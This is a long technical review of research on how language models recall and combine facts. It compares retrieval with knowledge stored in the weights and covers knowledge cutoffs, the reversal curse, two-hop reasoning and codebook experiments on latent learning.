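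These results don't fit well with the estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters, although the two studies used different questions. The recall test is also strict, since a model that fails only on the reversed questions counts as unable to recall the fact. Wikipedia's facts are fairly prominent, and an architect who appears in one obscure document may still be missing from the weights. But for a large recent model and a fact from Wikipedia, retrieval probably helps mostly by making information already in the weights usable. Calderon and colleagues suggest that further training could also make some of it usable.

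Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, isolated this second benefit by retrieving only from the model's own training text. They wanted the model to say "I don't know" when that text didn't cover the answer. To check what the text covered, they used Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose 207-billion-token training corpus is public.

For each TriviaQA question, the corpus was searched for documents that contained both the question's key names and the answer. A second language model read up to 100 of these and judged whether any was enough to answer the question. If none was, it checked ten more found by semantic search. The test set has 10,672 questions labelled as answerable from the corpus and 594 labelled as not. The judging model agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, so some labels are wrong.

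An earlier method classified questions as unanswerable for a model if the model failed to answer them reliably. Kusuma and colleagues found that the training text contained answers to 94.7% of the questions this method would classify as unanswerable.

Their own system, RETAIN, retrieves ten passages from the corpus. A fine-tuned copy of Pythia checks whether each passage contains enough to answer the question. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, a second fine-tuned copy answers from the first passage that passes this check. In the table, precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions it gets right.

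| System | Precision | Recall | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 30.3 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| Best method without retrieval | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.1 |
| Retrieval, no fine-tuning | 38.9 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Retrieval and trained reader, no check | 24.1 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Retrieval and check, untrained reader | 49.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| Full system | 62.8 | 54.9 | 58.6 |

Retrieval by itself raised recall by ten points, although every passage came from Pythia's training data. The full system improved most clearly on questions with few related documents in the corpus. A trained reader without the check did worse than Pythia alone, because it had learned to treat every passage as relevant.

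Only about 5% of the test questions are unanswerable, so the combined score mostly reflects how many answers are right and is a weak measure of honesty. On a separate set of 930 unanswerable questions, the full system refused to answer 88%. Whether it refuses depends on what the search finds in the training text, so it can correctly answer a question that Pythia's weights alone would have got wrong.

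Kusuma and colleagues also tried oracle retrieval. A suitable document from the training corpus gave a combined score of 68.3, compared with 60.6 for the document TriviaQA supplies. They take this as a sign that text from training works better as context than unfamiliar text. But the training documents had already passed the judging model's check, and the reader had been trained to read passages from the same corpus, so familiarity may not explain the higher score.

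### Facts from after the training cutoff

A recent fact is new to a model only if it dates from after the model's training data ends, and that date is hard to pin down. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where closed-book knowledge runs out, using 200 four-option multiple-choice questions about financial news for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. Guessing scores 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on questions about January 2025 and 27.2% on those about February 2025, the month Anthropic gives as the model's knowledge cutoff.

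Other models decline more gradually. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall for events in October 2025 and reaches its low level only for those in June 2026. This may be the frequency effect again, since people keep writing about an event for months, so a training set holds few documents about the latest events. Developers' published cutoff dates are also only a rough guide. GPT-6 Astra's is 30 April 2026, but its accuracy reaches its low level for events in June.

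Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, according to *BioStudyBench* (2026). The benchmark therefore uses only biomedical papers from after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it tests, and excludes 95 candidate papers that had appeared earlier as preprints.

Li and colleagues also asked models for companies' quarterly earnings per share, giving only the company and the quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the true figure 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after its knowledge had run out. An older control model also did worse on the later results, but Sol's drop was 47 percentage points larger. When the models were given earlier financial data and asked to forecast the same earnings, Sol's errors grew no more on the later results than the control's did.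 Sol recalled fewer of the later results, but there was no sign that it had become worse at using figures in its input.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search on 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the test was built. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, scored below 2% without search and 28–43% with it. The same models scored 51–77% with search on BrowseComp, an older set of difficult search questions, although people found the two sets about equally hard. Part of the higher score comes from knowledge stored in the weights, because some models could answer many BrowseComp questions without searching.

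In another experiment on BrowseComp questions, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from the datastore. Six models had averaged 26% closed-book, counting a question as solved if one of four attempts was right. When they searched the remaining documents, they averaged 6%. Failed retrieval can therefore still override a correct answer from the weights, as it did with Noel Black. But this test was harsher than an ordinary failed search because some of the remaining documents were deliberately misleading.

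A datastore can also be out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search made models 27 to 42 points more accurate at checking claims about changing facts. But when open models answered sports questions from the short snippets on the results page, 20% of their answers were outdated, compared with one in 48 when they opened a page and cited it.

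## Reversed facts and combined facts, with fine-tuning set against text in context

A model can recall a fact reliably and still fail a question that the fact answers. To study such failures, researchers invent facts that cannot be in the model's existing training data. They add these facts by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new text, and then test the model with latent questions about them. For comparison, they put the same text in the model's input instead of fine-tuning on it, which shows what retrieval could add if it found the right documents.

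### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities, each with a unique description such as the director of a certain film. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and paraphrased each one 30 times without changing the order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be turned round. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on all of them, they asked about the one-way facts in both directions, in wordings that the training text didn't contain. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

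| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned something, if the right name became more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They found no difference at any of four model sizes. Enlarging the training set from 3,000 to 40,000 examples didn't help either.

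Order mattered just as much for instructions. Llama models trained on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered over 80% of held-out questions correctly. When the training sentences put the answer before the question, accuracy was below 7%.

In a test on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid giving out information about individuals. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

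GPT-4 reverses a sentence in its input without trouble, so the cause of the failure seems to lie in what next-token training rewards. For the sentence about the lighthouse, the training loss has three parts:

−log p(Ilse Varnhem) − log p(designed the | Ilse Varnhem) − log p(Korrin lighthouse | Ilse Varnhem designed the)

The reversed question needs a high value for p(Ilse Varnhem | The architect of the Korrin lighthouse is), which appears nowhere in the loss. Probability theory does connect the two directions, through Bayes' rule:

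p(A | B) = p(B | A) · p(A) / p(B)

But a network computes each of these probabilities from a different input, and nothing in training forces them to agree. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a weight update on "A is B" probably changes how the network represents A, so that A leads to B, but leaves its representation of B mostly unchanged. They call the update myopic because it doesn't depend on whether the network will later need to predict A from B.

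When "A is B" appears in a text, "B is A" is more likely to appear too, and a good learner would pick up this pattern. GPT-3 didn't, even with 30 facts given in both orders as training examples. "The Reversal Curse" uses this point to answer the objection that a language model predicts what people write, not what is true, and so might have drawn the inference without ever producing it.

If the training objective is responsible, models with other objectives should do better, and some do. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage, are also less affected. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues that such a model can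 still retrieve what it stored from the forward sentence when the two names swap places.

More text alone does not fix the reversal curse in ordinary left-to-right models. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that it persists after trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare, and they propose training on reversed text as well. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a fine-tuned model failed the celebrity reversals however many attempts it was given.

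The same paper found that strict reversals stayed hard even for models trained to reason in writing before answering. That makes sense if models can recall a fact only in the direction they learned it. A model that produced the name Ilse Varnhem could recall what she designed and check it against the question, but the name of the lighthouse gives it no way to retrieve hers.

### The same data by fine-tuning and in context

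Berglund and colleagues tested reversal in the input only briefly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made it the main comparison. They gave one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same invented data in two ways, by fine-tuning it or by pasting the training set into its input. There was no retriever, so the model with the text in context had to find the relevant sentence among thousands. Every test was multiple choice, scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the different answers, which were not listed in the input.

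On the celebrity reversals, the model had to choose between the right name and three wrong ones. It scored close to 100% with the data in context, near chance (25%) without the data, and close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored below chance only because of a quirk in the test. It always preferred names that had followed a description in training, whatever description it was given. The equal probabilities that Berglund and colleagues found are a better guide, and they show that fine-tuning teaches the model nothing about the reverse direction.

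The second test replaced facts about celebrities with comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The training set held a hundred of these comparisons, each repeated in ten examples, and the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context still beat fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make it harder to reason over a long input. In preliminary experiments, the model also did worse on the celebrity set in context when nonsense words replaced the names.

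The syllogism test used 69 examples like "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose from six possible statements of how yomp and troff are related. Fine-tuning beat chance, perhaps because an associative cue happens to give the right conclusion for some syllogisms. Such cues fail for most forms, and the model did much better with the text in context.

The largest test, the semantic structure benchmark, more closely resembles a real body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles in a loosely encyclopedic style, and many of the articles repeat each other's facts. The wrong answers were hard to rule out by association because each was true of some other category.

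For this benchmark, the input held only a random eighth of the articles, because the model did worse with longer inputs. The fine-tuned model had therefore seen more text, which put the in-context approach at a slight disadvantage. In-context results were still better overall, with a small gain on rephrased facts, which test what the articles state explicitly, and much larger gains on reversals and syllogisms.

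The fine-tuned model got reversals right more often than chance, so weights can sometimes generalise too. Its training text contained many related facts, which can act as associative cues. For example, the statement that eagles have wings is a cue that eagles are a type of bird. The reversal curse in its strict form may therefore apply only to isolated facts. That would help explain how GPT-4 answered a third of the celebrity reversals correctly, although it may also have read some of those facts in both orders.

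The other exception is *category holdouts*, categories for which the training text gave only one fact, the parent category. The model was tested on everything that follows from that fact. For instance, if the only fact given was that a heron is a bird, the model would have to infer that herons have wings and are warm-blooded. Both methods performed poorly, and context brought hardly any improvement. One reason may be that the articles were sampled, and a random eighth could easily leave out the only fact about a category. If sampling isn't the reason, the result suggests that having the right text isn't enough when the model has no other cues.

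Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, though other researchers had already found each half of the pattern in several models. A small experiment with an invented mathematical procedure gave broadly the same ranking. Fine-tuning often did as well as or better than text in context once the researchers had added the model's own inferences to the training text, so the gap isn't a fixed limit of weights.

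### Two facts learned in separate documents

A reversed question can be answered from a single sentence, but a *two-hop question* needs two separate facts. An example is "On which island does Ilse Varnhem's lighthouse stand?", where the lighthouse is the *linking entity*, which the question describes but doesn't name. A model that may reason in writing can name the lighthouse first and then look up its island. Most of the experiments below forbid written reasoning, to test whether the weights can combine the facts directly.

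In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, they fine-tuned models on both facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, they fine-tuned the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-hop question for the test.

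The four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts almost perfectly. They could also answer most of the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they didn't. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right city was no more probable than a random one, as with reversed names.

The order in which the layers store the facts probably doesn't explain the failure to combine them. A network works through its layers in order, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. If the facts were placed at random, their order would be right about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50% instead of at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the higher ones, but accuracy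 stayed at chance.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. That success may be shallow, because the model can then learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. The models also did better without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs.

A third variation kept the two facts separate, but only one was new to the model. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created her favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall the second fact, such as who created Scala, in only about 65% of cases, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

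Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found nearly the same rate and a likely cause. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, on changed facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new facts almost without error. When a question combined a new fact with another, such as asking for the head of state of that person's country, they were right about 30% of the time, compared with 51–54% for pairs of facts they already had. In a quarter to a half of the errors, they answered with the linking entity, here "Japan".

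To see why, Shi examined the network's internal state at the words for "the person's country", which the second lookup begins to read in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had not brought this state any closer to the model's usual representation of Japan, because it had stored "Japan" near the output as a word to produce. Shi then changed only this state, replacing it by hand with the usual representation of the new country. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. The second lookup therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and a training method that builds on this finding removes most of the deficit.

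Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, attribute the failure to the second step instead. They trained a small transformer from scratch on symbols that stood for entities and relations. It could combine a new pair of facts if the second fact had already served as the second step of a combination in training, but it failed if that fact had appeared only by itself. The lower layers found the linking entity, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output and couldn't use that entity to look up the second fact.

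The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. In Shi's experiments, the second fact comes from pretraining, where it probably appeared in many settings, so only the new first fact causes a problem. When both facts are new, as with Russ and Hay, both problems could arise. That would explain why accuracy there is at chance rather than at 20% or 30%.

### Training from scratch

Fine-tuning might store facts in an unusual way, in which case these failures would be weak evidence about ordinary training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by training GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The training data included every separate fact about the held-out people, but no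 sentence or question that combined two of those facts. A typical test question would ask for the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend.

After fine-tuning on combined questions about other people, the smallest model correctly answered 93% of single-fact questions about the held-out people and 1% of the combined ones. The two larger models scored 94% and 1%. The failure at all three sizes is limited evidence that size doesn't matter, because the models range only from 124 million to 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues argue that size isn't the issue because extra parameters can't replace a missing training signal.

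They also tried adding combined facts about the other group of people, the "exposed" group, to the pretraining text. The next table gives results for some of the nine mixtures, using exposed people whose questions they had left out of fine-tuning:

| Combined facts added to pretraining | Exposed people, combined questions | Held-out people, single facts | Held-out people, combined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
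| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, also as structured data | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Naming the friend did not by itself teach the model anything useful. Leaving the name out helped a great deal, but only for the people in those sentences. The model had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Accuracy on questions that joined three facts stayed at 1–2% even for the exposed group.

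Controlled studies often train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this matters. They generated two separate worlds of 500 entities each and trained transformers with only a few million parameters on all the single facts of both. The training text combined facts from the first world only, and the models were tested on combinations from the second. A standard transformer and two existing *looped* designs, which run the same layers twice, never scored above 1.2% on this test, whether they were trained to predict only the answer or every token.

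Zhang and Chen then built their own looped design, Baton, which passes the linking entity from the first run to the second as if it were a word in the input. When they trained it on answers only, two of its three versions reached nearly 100%. With next-token training, one of these two dropped to zero. The other peaked at 78% on average, then declined, and ended anywhere between 14% and 86%.

Accuracy dropped to zero because next-token training interferes with the first step. In "the mother of Ann's birthplace is", the model should work out who the mother is by the time it has read "Ann's", but training pushes it to predict the next word, "birthplace", instead. The fault resembles the one behind the reversal curse, since the loss rewards predicting the next word but not making an inference that a later question will need. With this one target removed from the loss, accuracy peaked at 81–98%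 and then declined. The decline came from the second step, because the model could still recall both facts while its accuracy was dropping.

### Current models without written reasoning

These experiments use new facts, small models or both. With real facts from pretraining, a model may have seen the first and last entity together and remember the answer instead of combining two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions where this might have happened. The best models still combined 80% of the pairs when the linking entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A single average for "two-hop reasoning" can hide this difference.

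In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of weights and context in current models. They built questions from chains of Wikidata facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and switched off written reasoning. For the closed-book test, they kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. For the in-context test, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, along with 16 distractor chains.

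On questions that combined two facts, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models scored 100% in context and 37–64% from their weights. With four facts, they scored at most 12% from their weights, while Kimi still scored 81% in context. The scores from weights may be slightly too high, because the training text may directly link entities that should be connected only through others. The researchers removed chains with such a link in Wikidata, but they couldn't search the training text.

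Models also struggle to combine facts in context when the chain is long. With six facts, the three models scored 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from weights. They scored 36–71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both sources. For long chains, retrieved text seems to work best when the weights already hold much of the same information.

Proprietary models may have got further. In an informal test in 2026, Subramani wrote 24 questions and told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer immediately. For one question, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70% and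 Sol zero. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five steps and Sol two or three.

The sample is small, and a model may find some answers without taking every step. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning. Subramani suspects that Astra has a looped design and that this helps. Such a design would fit the laboratory results on looped models, but Raschka treats reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

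These measurements weaken the older finding, because some language models can now combine facts from their weights without writing out the steps. But the facts in these tests all come from pretraining, and the evidence about newly taught facts still holds, at least for models of the size that Shi tested in November 2026.

Most users also have no reason to forbid written reasoning, and even 2024 models could combine new facts when allowed to use it. Written reasoning helps much less with a strict reversal, because the first step already requires the model to recall the fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. Reversed facts are therefore a stronger case than combined facts for giving a current model an external memory.

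### Combining facts that are already in the prompt

Models also have to learn to combine facts in context during training, and they learn it late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for a birth year that the text gave only indirectly. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. Most models stayed near that level, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and only when the prompt contained no other text.

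Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. Large current models have overcome this in at least one setting, ImplicitHop, where they had perfect two-fact scores with 16 distractor chains.

Models still struggle with some two-step questions. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections of a random network with 50 to 60 points and asked the models to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40%. Unlike a Wikidata chain, which has one path to follow, the network gives each point several neighbours, and the model also has to rule out points that a shorter path reaches.

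*CRiT-QA* (2026) is closer to a real search because it gives models whole passages and distractors that resemble the right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 45% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions exactly right. GPT-4o's score on a measure that gives credit for partial matches dropped from 53 to 37. Questions with more hops also came with more distractors, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of steps alone.

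### Finding the second document

A working system also has to find both facts. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared retrieval with fine-tuning on Wikipedia text about events of 2024, which their three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, had never seen. Each question offered four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

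| Model | No new text | Fine-tuned on the articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Retrieval clearly beat fine-tuning on the articles, but the fine-tuning was light. It changed only a small set of added weights, and it may have left out most of the text, because the stated settings cut training sequences off after 300 tokens and the pieces of text were 1,000 tokens long.

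Yang and colleagues had two language models write questions about the same passages, then used one model's questions for training and the other's for the test. Fine-tuning on questions scored highest, but the fine-tuned models had already practised on the same events in the same format, so this doesn't show that weights generalise better than retrieved text.

The study also provides little evidence about finding a second document. The question writers saw one passage of 200 tokens at a time, so a single stored chunk could often hold everything a question needed. Retrieval also added around 30 points on QASC, a set of science questions designed to combine separate sentences, but those figures measure only final answers, not how often the search found both sentences.

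The lighthouse on Osmer shows the difficulty. The question names Ilse Varnhem, so a search will probably find the sentence about her. The other sentence, "The Korrin lighthouse stands on Osmer", shares only the general idea of a lighthouse on an island with the question, so it matches no better than any other sentence about a lighthouse on an island. If the datastore holds 400 such sentences, and the sentence about Varnhem takes one of the five places in the reader's input, the right sentence has about a 1% chance of being in the other four.

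A better embedding model can't do much about this, because the question doesn't contain the word that sets the Korrin lighthouse apart from the others. The system has to read the first document, take the name "Korrin" from it and search again. With the name in the query, the second search is as easy as the first.

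## Unused entries in a codebook, learned with a perfect retriever

A system that has to search twice can fail at either search, which makes it hard to tell how much the right text would have helped. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Latent learning* by using oracle retrieval.

The researchers also trained their models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew everything in it. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in June 2026. Its title borrows a term from psychology for learning something that is not useful yet but may be later.

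### Inputs, tasks and latent tasks

In the formal account, each training sequence has the form [x, t, f(x, t)], where x is an input, t is a *task cue* and f(x, t) is the correct output. For text, x could be the sentences of a document, t a question about it and f(x, t) the answer. The model learns to predict every part of the sequence, including x, so a later failure can't mean that training let the model ignore the input.

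Many questions have the same answer whether or not the document is present. For these questions, f(x′, t) = f(x, t), where x′ is another input, such as an empty one. This redundancy makes closed-book answers possible, because a model that has learned the answer with the document present can give it from the question alone.

Lampinen and colleagues call a second task t′ latent when its answer also follows from x and the model has learned t′ on other documents, but training never paired it with x. They claim that training on x with t will generally not enable the model to perform t′ without x in the input. The claim holds even for a model that would predict t′ as a likely next question after reading x, and would answer it correctly with x in the input. A model can predict a question without working out the answer, so training doesn't store the answer in the weights.

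In the lighthouse example, x is the sentence "Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse", t asks what she designed, and t′ asks who designed the lighthouse. With x′ as the empty input, the four conditions of the reversal test look like this:

| Condition | What the model reads | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, with context: [x, t] | Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse. What did Ilse Varnhem design? | right |
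| Forward, without context: [x′, t] | What did Ilse Varnhem design? | right |
| Reversed, with context: [x, t′] | Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse. Who designed the Korrin lighthouse? | right |
| Reversed, without context: [x′, t′] | Who designed the Korrin lighthouse? | wrong |

In these terms, retrieval replaces x′ with x, which turns the fourth condition into the third.

Lampinen and colleagues see the same gap in the two-hop failures and in cases where a model learns a fact in one language but can't produce it in another.

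They don't claim that weights fail to generalise at all. A model that has learned a task well can apply it to new inputs, and it picks up simple associations among inputs, cues and outputs. In the extreme case where every task has the same output for x, a model could answer t′ correctly for x without having seen the two together.

The claim covers only latent tasks that are "sufficiently different" from the trained ones. The account has no measure of this difference, so we can't use it alone to predict which held-out questions a model will fail. Lampinen and colleagues present it as a sketch and note that the input, question and answer aren't cleanly separate in ordinary text.

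### A codebook with entries that training never uses

In the codebook task, a codebook is a table that maps each input symbol to an output symbol, as in a simple cipher. The researchers generated 4,096 codebooks, each with its own identifier. Each codebook maps the same 40 input symbols in a different way, using outputs from a shared set of 128. A model that learns them all has to store about 164,000 pairs.

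Here is a miniature codebook, K17, with only four inputs. Its training documents come in three types:

| Type of document | Example | Number per codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | K17: A = 31, B = 8, C = 77, D = 52 | 1 |
| Encoding | K17: B A B becomes 8 31 8 | 64 |
| Definition and encoding | K17: A = 31, B = 8, C = 77, D = 52. A A B becomes 31 31 8 | 64 |

The researchers left certain entries of some codebooks out of all the encoding exercises. In K17, these entries are C and D. Both appear in all 65 documents that define K17, but the model never has to encode either one with K17. It does encode these symbols with other codebooks, so neither the symbols nor the task is new to it.

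The latent test uses only the unused entries and leaves out the definition. Other tests check that the model has everything it needs to pass:

| Test | Prompt | Correct output | Result without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the definition | K17, definition | A = 31, B = 8, C = 77, D = 52 | good |
| Encode with practised entries | K17: A B B A | 31 8 8 31 | good |
| Encode with unused entries, definition given | K17: A = 31, B = 8, C = 77, D = 52. D C C | 52 77 77 | good |
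| Encode with unused entries, no definition (latent) | K17: D C C | 52 77 77 | close to zero |

The model can recite that C stands for 77 and can encode with that entry when the definition is in its input, but it can't encode with it from its weights alone.

In the codebook task, the model fails to use the stored entry even though the definition and the test both put C first and 77 second. Order therefore can't explain this failure, though it might be enough to explain the reversal curse, where a reversed question requires a fact in an order that next-token training never rewarded.

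The most likely cause is that the model learns reciting and encoding as separate skills in its weights. In a definition, it predicts 77 straight after "C =". In an encoding exercise, it has to find the symbol at the matching place in the string and output its code. Training on definitions changes the weights in ways that help the model recite them, but nothing ensures that encoding uses the same stored entry.

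Experiments on pretrained models also suggest that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that copying part of a network's internal state from one prompt into another can restore recall of a stored fact. In Pythia-410M, accuracy was 96.3% when the copied state came from a prompt about the same fact and 95.1% when it came from a prompt about a different fact. States from prompts about currencies or populations worked nearly as well. The copied state therefore mostly supplies information that isn't specific to the fact. Much of this may be the wording at the end of the prompt, since a state that carried no entity still produced an accuracy of about 73%. The codebook model may similarly store the entry for C in a form that the wording of an encoding exercise doesn't retrieve.

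The test also requires the model to encode immediately. If it first wrote out the definition of K17, which it can do, it would have the definition in its input and could probably encode from that. The question includes the codebook's identifier, which specifies the definition to write out. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* shows a similar approach working for syllogisms. After being trained to recall relevant facts in writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well from its weights as with the whole training set in its input.

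### Reversals with almost every example supplied

Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 only 30 facts in both orders, which may have been too few for it to learn that a sentence can be reversed. Lampinen and colleagues gave their model nearly 20,000 such facts.

Their facts connect 1,000 invented entities through 20 relations, each of which has a reverse. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". There are 20,000 forward facts and 20,000 reversals. The training text included all the forward facts and 19,800 of the reversals, and the remaining 200 reversals were the test set. The researchers added random tokens before and after the sentences to avoid exact repetition. One eighth of the training documents contained both a fact and its reversal, but none contained a held-out reversal.

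The model learned the forward facts and could recall them after unfamiliar opening tokens. It could also reverse a fact when the forward sentence was in its input, but without that sentence its accuracy on the held-out reversals was close to zero. A lack of examples can't explain the failure, because the model had seen 99% of all reversals. It had stored thousands of reversed facts one by one, but still couldn't reliably reverse a fact it had stored in only one direction.

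But this result depends on next-token training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models from scratch on the same reversal task with other objectives. A masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, got 100% of the held-out reversals right from its weights. An ordinary left-to-right model reached 99.5% when each training sentence followed a copy of itself with some words hidden, and the loss covered only the complete sentence. To predict "dax" at the start of "dax are fiercer than fep", the model could then use a copy that showed "fep".

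So weights can store the information needed to answer a reversed question. However, both methods train the model to produce the first entity when given the second, which is what the test requires. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked the first entity, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. In the terms of the formal account, masking turns a latent task into one that training covers. In their analysis of the networks' internal states, the two directions also looked like separate entries, with no sign of a single fact that the model could use in both directions.

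It is less clear that masking would help with the codebooks, because their definitions already put the input before the output. The model instead lacks practice in using the entry for a different task.

### Supplying the right document

For the retrieval condition, Lampinen and colleagues put several other documents before the one the model had to predict. At least one contained relevant information, such as the definition of K17 for an exercise with K17, and the others were distractors chosen at random. Across the paper's tasks, the model received three to seven retrieved documents, including the distractors. This lengthened the inputs from 32 to 128 tokens for reversals and from 256 to 2,048 for codebooks.

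The retrieved text added nothing to the training loss, because the model never had to predict it. The error signal still passed back through this text, so training adjusted how the network processed it. Both models were 12-layer transformers, tiny by the standards of current language models.

Retrieval was available during both training and testing, so the experiment compares two ways of training a model rather than measuring the effect of adding a search engine to one already trained.

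Both models did well on the supporting tests, such as reciting definitions and encoding with practised entries. On the latent tests, only the model with retrieval did better than chance, and it did very well on the unused codebook entries and the held-out reversals. The results were consistent across four training runs.

Much of this success follows from the baseline model's ability to encode with unused entries when the definition was in the same document. A perfect retriever therefore only has to provide the definition. The retrieval model still has to learn to find the useful document among the distractors and apply it to another document, which turned out to be hard to learn from retrieved documents alone.

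### Other explanations for the gain

Retrieval changes more than the information available. It also makes the network process more text at each step and puts each fact in more varied surroundings, either of which might improve learning. Lampinen and colleagues tested both possibilities, and they also tested whether the model needs documents that state something and then use it:

| Condition | Held-out reversals | Unused codebook entries |
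|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | close to zero | close to zero |
| No retrieval, much larger batches | no notable gain | no notable gain |
| Irrelevant documents only | no gain | no result |
| Right document, but no training documents that state and then use information | about 12% | about 6% |
| Right document, full training text | high | high |

A *batch* is the set of examples a model processes before each weight update. With the larger batches, the baseline model's loss included all the extra text, so it trained on far more tokens than the retrieval model. This made almost no difference to its results on the latent tests, so its problem was evidently not too little exposure to the facts.

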